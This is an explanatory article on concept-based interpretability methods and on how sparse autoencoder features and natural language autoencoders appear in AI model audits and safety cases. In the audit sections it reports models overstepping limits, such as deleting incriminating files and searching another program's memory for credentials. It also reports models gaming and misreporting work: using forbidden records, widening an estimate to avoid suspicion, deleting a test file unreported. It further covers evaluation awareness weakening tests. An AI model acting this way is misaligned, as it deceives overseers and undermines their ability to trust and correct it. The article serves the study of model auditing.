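# What the failures of concept-based explanation predict for model audits that use sparse dictionaries

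## Concept bottlenecks, concept vectors and sparse dictionaries

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It describes a network in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "has black wings". A network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers, the last of which gives the answer. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single activation often does not match any concept.

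A concept bottleneck model has to predict named concepts before it predicts anything else. A concept activation vector is a direction that an analyst finds in the activations of an already trained network. A sparse autoencoder, the newest of the three methods, learns thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations, and analysts name them afterwards. Developers of language models now cite its output in safety assessments. The two older methods have a documented record of misleading their users, and whether sparse autoencoders share those faults depends a good deal on how each method works.

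### Concept bottleneck models

An ordinary image classifier predicts a bird's species directly from the pixels of a photograph. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from that list alone. The idea predates the dominance of deep learning, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave it its current form.

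Let $x$ be the photograph, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ its $k$ concepts and $y$ the species. An encoder $g$ maps the photograph to predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a predictor $f$ maps those to an answer, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The predictor never receives the photograph. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to $k$ numbers, and added a training loss that ties each number to one concept. Their bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, several of which described wing colour ("the wing is black", "the wing is red"). The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

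Both halves need training, and there is more than one way to go about it. In the independent scheme, $g$ learns attributes from photographs while $f$ separately learns species from the true attribute labels. In the sequential scheme, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, mistakes included. The joint scheme trains both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

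Here $i$ runs over the training photographs and $j$ over the concepts. $L_Y$ penalises a wrong species prediction, and $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong value for concept $j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept losses count relative to the species loss. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the model approaches an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer, and as $\lambda$ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme.

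On the bird photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test set, against 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard classifier. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong. So joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy, because the species loss can reshape what $g$ outputs. That result used $\lambda = 0.01$, which puts little weight on the concepts. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, since $f$ learns from clean labels and then has to work with noisy predictions.

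Designers also choose what form of output $g$ passes on. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions. A soft concept is a real number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for "black wings". A hard concept is 1 if that number is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The sequential and joint bird models of 2020 passed on logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A real-valued score can carry more information than whether the named concept is present, and researchers call this extra information leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists hard concepts and separate training as remedies.

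The design's main appeal is that a user can correct the model's concept scores. Suppose the model misnames a bird in a photograph, and a birder notices a low score for "black wings" although the wings are plainly black. She corrects the score, and $f$ recomputes the answer without any retraining. When the scores are logits, she cannot just enter a 1 for a concept that is present, so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its range over the training data if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They corrected all the wing colours together, as one question about the bird. They used the dataset's own labels in place of a birder's corrections, which makes the results optimistic, as they acknowledged. Accuracy rose substantially, and it rose most in the independent model.

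In their second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But a joint model trained on the same X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the researchers put in the true concept values. An intervention works only if $f$ uses each score as a measure of the concept it is labeled with, and this model's $f$ had learned to use scores that had drifted from their concepts.

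Intervening on a concept also has a limited reach. It changes the model's value for that concept, so the result is a fact about the model and not about birds. In the standard design, correcting one concept also leaves the model's estimates of the others unchanged. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that telling the model that the wings are black does not change its estimate of the beak.

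This design assumes that the concepts capture everything in the photograph that is relevant to the species. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers on these models, states this assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once $c$ is known, the input $x$ provides no further information about $y$. The assumption fails when the concept set is incomplete, as it often is. According to the survey, early work needed people to label every concept in the training data, whereas newer models often get their labels from networks trained on images and text together, or discover the concepts from data without labels.

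### Finding concepts in a trained network

Most networks have no concept bottleneck, so an analyst who wants to explain one in terms of concepts has to look for them after training. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name for image networks. For each unit in a layer, the method marks the image regions where the unit's activation is in the top 0.5%. It then names the unit after the human-labelled concept whose regions overlap most with these, provided the overlap passes a threshold. The method is limited by its labelled images, because a unit that tracks something nobody labelled will score as uninterpretable.

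Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept instead of a unit in the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017) designed it to work on any concept an analyst can illustrate with examples, even if the network's training data had no label for it.

An analyst wants to know whether black wings matter to an ordinary bird classifier's "crow" answers. She collects some photographs of birds with black wings and some random photographs. These are the probe dataset, the examples on which she runs the network to explain it. She picks a layer with $m$ activations and records them for each photograph $x$, which gives a point $a(x)$ in $m$-dimensional space. She then fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the black-winged photographs and the random ones. The concept activation vector is the unit vector $v$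 perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the black-winged side.

So far this only finds a direction. To connect it to the answer, let $h_k(a)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives to class $k$, here "crow", when the chosen layer has activations $a$. The directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

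measures how fast the crow score changes as the activations move a tiny step towards "black wings". In a toy layer with two activations, a gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a concept vector of $(0.6, 0.8)$ give $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. That is positive, so for this photograph a nudge towards black wings raises the crow score.

The analyst repeats this for every photograph in the set $X_k$ of crows and reports the share with a positive derivative:

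$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the derivative is positive for 180 of 200 crow photographs, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so a barely positive one counts as much as a large one, and a score of 0.9 does not mean that black wings supply 90% of the crow score.

In the original demonstration, the method found that "striped" was important for "zebra" in two widely used image networks. Thirty pictures per concept, taken from an image search, were enough to find that "arms" mattered to one network's "dumbbell" answers. But Kim and colleagues warned that a linear classifier will return some vector for any set of pictures, including a random one. They therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and kept the concept only if the resulting scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer,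 this test ruled out a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras.

TCAV's developers also checked its scores against an independent measure of what networks relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the results. This is decent evidence that the method can work when the candidate concepts are few and clearly separate.

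Koh and colleagues compared this kind of after-the-fact reading with their bottleneck. Linear classifiers fitted to a standard bird network got about 9% of the attributes wrong, three times the bottleneck's rate. Koh and colleagues also objected that even a direction that predicts "black wings" well does not show how to change that concept alone in the network, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the answer. A directional derivative partly addresses this by measuring the effect of very small steps along the direction.

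### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can test only the concepts an analyst thinks of, which is a bigger limitation with a language model because it handles text on almost any subject. The analyst could instead examine the model's neurons one at a time, but neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

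The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, which causes interference, where one property looks like a faint trace of another. Rare properties cause little interference because they seldom appear together. Spaces with many dimensions also have far more room, because the number of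 almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

This doesn't guarantee that every property gets a direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model, describes a regime in which directions overlap and the network still drops some properties altogether. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far the toy model's behavior carries over to large models.

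If activations really are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that somebody trains on the activations of a finished model while leaving the model itself untouched. Let $a$ be the activation vector at some layer for one token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

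$$z_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot a + b_i).$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from these:

$$\hat{a} = b_0 + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the same space where TCAV's $v$ lives. The full set of them is the sparse dictionary, and a feature is one direction together with its activation $z_i$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average,

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

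The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term penalises activity, so that most $z_i$ end up at exactly zero, and the constant $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Each activation is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate. This is the version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists over a dozen later variants, such as TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

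Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

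The loss function has no term for what a feature means or how it affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring those effects during training, because they can then serve as an independent check. But because the loss also ignores meaning, a new dictionary is a very long list of unnamed directions whose meaning, according to *SAGE* (2025), "must be inferred post-hoc".

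#### How features get their descriptions

People cannot name millions of features by hand, so a language model does it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. They collected passages on which a feature was active and had GPT-4 write a short description of what the passages had in common. Then a language model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and they scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

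The first five features in one dictionary, listed in arbitrary order, all had fluent descriptions, but their scores varied widely. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly below the 0 expected of an uninformative description. On average, the features still scored well above neurons and other baselines in the early layers, but this advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer.

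A feature's description depends heavily on which passages the describing model gets. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their autoencoders over 10 million tokens of text and gave Llama 3.1 70B forty short excerpts per feature, with the activating tokens marked. When they used the excerpts with the highest activations, the descriptions were concise and specific but often failed to cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all strengths could produce descriptions too broad to be informative. Templeton and colleagues similarly found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions.

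The process is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $200 per million features, and scoring has become cheaper too. For their detection score, a language model reads a description and picks out the passages on which the feature should be active. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for SAEs, does this with fourteen passages per feature, ten of them random. Many researchers look features up on Neuronpedia, a public website, instead of running the pipeline themselves. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that the site's default descriptions come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Descriptions by stronger models, such as GPT-5, are also available.

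Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that had no simple description in terms of its activating text but made the model produce words related to reputation. It makes sense to study such a feature by changing it and observing the output.

#### Steering and ablation

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation vector and then running the rest of the model. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature active on apostrophes. The prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model used the feature to complete words like "let's".

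Steering means setting $z_i$ to a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. They also steered a feature that responded to many kinds of mistakes in computer code. When they set it to a high value, the model invented an error message for code that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value on code that contained a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

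These demonstrations show that the directions have effects that fit their descriptions. But Koh and colleagues kept edited scores, such as a birder's corrections, inside the range seen in training, while steering at ten times the maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. An effect at that strength is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

### Where the methods differ

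The designers of a bottleneck choose its concepts before training, and the original version needs labels for each one. An analyst using TCAV also chooses the concepts, but does so after the model is trained and with less labelling. Nobody chooses the features in a sparse dictionary, which are whatever directions lowered the loss on the activations used to train it. An SAE can therefore contain a feature that detects code errors even though nobody asked for one, but someone who wants a feature for a particular concept can only search the dictionary and may not find it.

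Whether the model has to compute through a concept matters more to anyone who wants to cite that concept as the reason for a behaviour. A bottleneck model has to, because its answer can depend on the photograph only through the 112 numbers, though those numbers may also carry other information. Knab and colleagues stress that concept vectors and sparse dictionaries differ from bottlenecks because they come after training and place no constraint on it. The language model runs exactly the same without the autoencoder. A feature's activity on some text therefore doesn't prove that the model used it, and evidence of use has to come from experiments such as ablation.

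The three methods also name concepts at different stages. A concept bottleneck starts with the names, and training on labels makes each number match its name, more or less closely. With TCAV, the analyst chooses a word, collects pictures to match it, and derives the vector from those pictures. In a sparse dictionary, the direction is already fixed when someone guesses at a word for it. If a bottleneck gives a brown bird a high score for "black wings", anyone can see from the photograph that the score is wrong. If a feature described as "birds with black wings" is active on a sentence about a brown owl, the feature may be noisy or the description may be too narrow, and there is no label to settle which.

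## How sparse features are used in model audits and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The argument connects a main claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our code if we let it edit the codebase", to evidence, such as test results, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check.

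Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 coding tasks, each with an opportunity for sabotage, and the model never takes one. This result supports the safety case's top claim only if the model behaves the same way in real work as in tests. That premise may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Another 1,000 tests of the same kind won't fix this problem, but evidence from the model's internals might. An auditor could look for signs that the model represented the tasks as tests, which would support a presence claim. She could then suppress that representation and see whether the model still behaved well, which would bear on a causal claim. She might also want to argue that the model had no thought of deceiving anyone, on the grounds that no feature for deception fired. This would be an absence claim, the kind a safety case most obviously needs.

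Anthropic has made all three kinds of claim in system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 bases the choice of safeguards on automated tests of what the model can do, and uses findings from sparse features in a broader assessment of whether it behaves as intended. System cards are not safety cases, but Anthropic's separate risk reports are closer to them in form, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an update to those reports' "claims and core argument". Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not anything in the model's activations. Anthropic's closest equivalent to a safety case built on sparse features is therefore a system card that uses them as supporting evidence.

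### Where the features came from

Anthropic trained the dictionary for Sonnet 4.5 on the model's middle layer, using a snapshot saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, also from a post-training snapshot. The dictionary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations, came from the same depth.

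Analysts then applied these dictionaries to other snapshots of the same model. With Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they first checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, though this doesn't show that each feature kept the same meaning.

One of the Sonnet 4.5 features is numbered 1,016,802, which suggests that the dictionary has more than a million features. Anthropic has narrowed the features down in two ways. For Sonnet 4.5, analysts ranked features by how much their activations changed between an early snapshot and the final model. This method can find features that nobody was looking for. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, analysts also started from a list of concepts, such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept, then identified the features that distinguished them. Like TCAV,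 this second method finds only concepts that somebody thought to list.

The feature labels were based on the passages that activated a feature most and the output words that its direction made more likely. A language model wrote most of the labels for Sonnet 4.5's features. People wrote their own labels for a few features of special interest, including all four that the audit's main finding depends on.

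### Presence claims

That finding concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic ran the early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of honeypots, made-up scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. A feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" grew more than any other on two of the sets and was among the five that grew most on the other two. "Machine-generated text", "Fictional content and entities" and "Rationalism and AI safety" also ranked high on some sets. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representation of these scenarios as artificial had strengthened over training.

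The design has some strengths. On one set of honeypots, analysts measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about tests could not have activated the features. Features barely changed on ordinary documents like those used in early training, which is evidence against a general drift.

Still, none of the four labels is "this is a test". The synthetic honeypots are machine-generated text, so a feature for machine-generated text could fire on them whether or not the model recognises a test. The same top-ten lists include "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" and "Word fragments and partial tokens". The analysts sensibly passed over these in favour of features clearly related to tests, but that selection was their own judgement rather than an output of the dictionary.

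The model's behaviour independently supported the claim. Over training, remarks that a scenario looked like a test became increasingly common in the model's responses. When Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the output probabilities of Sonnet 4.5 and those of the older Sonnet 4, these remarks became even more common and often appeared earlier in the response.

A presence claim is true only if the feature's description fits whatever makes it fire on these particular inputs and the concept is present in the sense that matters to the auditor. For example, a deception feature may fire because the model is deceiving someone, or because the input is a novel about a swindler.

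To monitor Mythos Preview, Anthropic's analysts periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each chosen feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

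One of the surviving transcripts shows the value and limits of this. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered the plan. Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The feature led people to a flawed training task, which is useful even if "guilt" is the wrong word, but anyone who wants to cite the guilt itself needs the label to be accurate. Features can be wrong fairly often and still help people choose which transcripts to read, but a safety case needs them to be more reliable.

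### Causal claims

Even an accurate claim that a concept is present in a model doesn't establish what the concept does. In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so the analysts suspected a deliberate lie. They then computed an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another and the output. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's. The deception features fired on the words after the answer, too late to have produced it. Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive the user, but that it represented what it had written as misleading after writing it.

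An auditor who looked only at the active features would have reported a lie. The timing and the graph together led to a different explanation, and a feature's description includes neither.

The more common causal test is to change a representation and observe how the model's behaviour changes. For Sonnet 4.5, analysts chose fourteen directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were dictionary features, including the four above. The other four were contrastive vectors, which are closely related to concept activation vectors. Each is computed by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The analysts inhibited each direction by steering the model the opposite way at every token, and ran the steered model on 100 honeypot prompts.

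Without steering, the model mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the fourteen directions significantly reduced these mentions. Inhibiting some directions also produced misaligned actions, usually on 5% of prompts or fewer and on 8–9% at most. In one scenario, the steered model deleted files that would have incriminated it, which the unsteered model had refused to do. Unsteered Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts.

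The analysts also steered along ten random dictionary features at the same strength, to check whether any strong steering would have disrupted the model. Mentions of tests fell by less, and misaligned actions stayed at zero. This is the best control in the audit, although ten is a small sample.

On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, inhibition raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few cases, but on scenarios about financial crime the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests.

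That conclusion holds only if the directions carry evaluation awareness and little else of importance. Anthropic itself noted that a direction might combine the recognition of tests with a disposition to behave ethically, in which case inhibiting it would weaken both. It considered this unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the passages that activate the features don't suggest ethics. But the second reason relies on the same kind of evidence that produced the features' descriptions, so it can't rule out that a feature carries information its top passages don't reveal.

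A causal claim also has to hold at the strengths that occur naturally. The analysts tuned the steering by hand for the largest effect that left the model coherent, so the experiment gives little evidence about ordinary fluctuations. They therefore also sampled ten unsteered responses to each of the 100 prompts, using an earlier snapshot of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four features predicted good and bad behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore probably play a small part in unsteered behaviour.

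In one coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed and searched for them in another program's memory while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Analysts found that both amplifying and inhibiting this feature reduced the searching, although one would expect amplification to increase it. The model stopped and refused to continue when they amplified the feature, but pursued the task by ordinary means when they inhibited it. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it.

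Anthropic suggests that such features encode both the idea of a transgressive act and a negative judgment of it, so weak steering makes the act more salient and strong steering triggers a refusal. This explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, but the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

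The claim that a feature causes a behaviour is too crude for a safety case, because the sign of the effect can depend on the steering strength and on the model snapshot. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. A steering result from an early version of a model may therefore not hold for the version that customers get. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview used early versions.

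In its later causal tests of evaluation awareness, on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic inhibited only contrastive vectors, not dictionary features. In Opus 4.6, inhibiting one of the four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse, while inhibiting the others had little more effect than random controls. Anthropic noted two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises attempted misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect it in real use too.

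### Absence claims

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. This finding rested partly on the features that changed over training, which included "no deception or secrecy-related features". Anthropic added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and did not conclusively rule out that possibility.

The search would also have missed a deception feature that was equally active at the start and the end of post-training, however strongly it fired, because it ranked features by how much their activity changed.

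A narrower absence claim concerns a single query written by an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had been instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic says that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared.

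That later firing makes the inference better than most, because it shows that the dictionary had features for cheating and that they could activate in this transcript. Their earlier inactivity is therefore informative. But a feature that responds mostly to the use of stolen answers may not activate on a plan to peek.

A claim that a concept is absent depends on more conditions than a claim that it is present. The dictionary must contain a feature for the concept, and the analysts must have found it and labelled it correctly. The feature must also fire reliably when the concept is present, at the layer and on the tokens they examined. If any of these conditions fails, the analysts will see no sign of the concept whether or not it is there.

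A little arithmetic shows how much depends on reliability. Say an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model represents a plan to deceive. Suppose the relevant feature would fire in 60% of such cases and never otherwise. If it stays silent, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.043,$$

or about 4%. If the feature would fire in 99% of such cases, silence brings the chance down to about 0.1%. And if the dictionary has no such feature, silence leaves it at 10%. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives no estimate of this rate for deception, so a reader can't tell which of these situations applies.

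Anthropic has published one case in which the lack of a matching dictionary feature was probably misleading. An early version of Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, and its final report didn't mention the deletion. A different interpretability tool, which describes activations in words, produced phrases about graders and penalties on roughly 10% of the tokens. A dictionary feature for self-aware rule-breaking was also active, but the analysts found no feature for awareness of a grader. They trusted the other tool and suspected the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature.

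They may well be right, since the instructions mentioned that passing the tests would earn reward. They found the gap only by using a second method, because nothing about the dictionary revealed it.

### Natural language autoencoders

That second method has since moved to the centre of Anthropic's audits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. Where a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a short list of active features, a natural language autoencoder turns it into a paragraph of text. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, takes an activation vector $a$ and writes a description $t$. Another, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for keeping the error

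$$\lVert a - R(t) \rVert^2, \qquad t \sim V(a),$$

as small as possible on average. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and they first practise on summaries that another Claude model has written. The finished versions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

A verbaliser appeals to auditors because its output is readable at once and can describe anything that language can express, whereas a sparse dictionary has a fixed stock of features that somebody has to name afterwards. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the two methods gave consistent results. A dictionary feature for Russia fired before the message contained any direct cue, and the verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts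 into English but left the responses in their original languages.

A verbaliser's texts are easy to read, but they contain made-up details. Given a passage that refers to a historical dynasty, for example, a verbaliser may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors tend to fit the passage's theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They advise reading the texts for themes and repeated claims rather than details.

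The paper also acknowledges that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. Initial training on summaries, and a penalty for drifting away from it, keep the text in ordinary prose. A description could still, in principle, leak information to the reconstructor through wording that means nothing to a human reader.

As a causal check, the researchers took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", edited it to be about a mouse, and turned the difference between the two texts into a steering direction. The steering succeeded about half the time.

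The cards show fairly clearly that audits moved away from dictionary features, though not exactly when. In the February and April 2026 audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, analysts used dictionary features alongside verbalisers. By September, the white-box section of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card relies on natural language autoencoders and reports no dictionary features. Anthropic says it also relied on these autoencoders for Claude Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator reads transcripts already flagged by behavioural monitoring alongside the decoded text, and looks for places where the two diverge. In one case, an early snapshot told a user that a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, but it could not run anything, and the decoded text described the passage as fabricated.

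Anthropic found nothing in these cases that it considered a sign of significant misalignment. That section reports no steering experiments, so its claims are presence claims. They rest on a more expressive instrument than the dictionary, but lack the causal tests that accompanied Sonnet 4.5's features.

All of this is one company's practice. Sparse features are still useful because each feature is a fixed direction that an analyst can measure on a million transcripts and compare between snapshots. This is harder to do with freshly written paragraphs.

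### Whether behavioural tests are enough

The case for looking inside a model depends on how much behavioural tests can establish on their own. Governance calls for claims about how models behave in deployment. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits the company to assess and publish the catastrophic risks its models pose, and these risks lie mostly in situations that no test reproduces.

In 2026, outside testers reported that evaluation awareness was undermining their results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tested two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for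 or against the model's alignment.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that an auditor can't solve this by discarding the transcripts in which the model mentions a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the older models.

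Rare misbehaviour is also hard to detect, because a model that misbehaved once in a million conversations could pass any feasible number of tests. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could deliberately act this rarely by telling it to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 samples. It took the action 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, and never when it had to devise one. This behavioural test suggests that evading tests in this way is difficult for now. White-box methods don't help much with rare events, because they can only detect features that fire in conversations that have taken place.

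Anthropic has used model internals to check the behavioural evidence. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, it recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card discusses them under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", where they serve much the same purpose as the missing premise in the coding example. But the rules Anthropic applied to the release of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 depend on a model's capabilities. They don't specify how well anyone must understand its internals, or what an auditor would have to find there to stop a release.

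This gap is more visible in the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools again reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

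*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong three days after the release, objected that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers don't know how far to discount the good results. The objection is fair, because a judge who connects a readout to a choice is making a causal claim from reading a transcript, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 audit, although its steering was tuned by hand, suppressed the representation and measured how behaviour changed.

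## Three views on whether the earlier failures apply to sparse dictionaries

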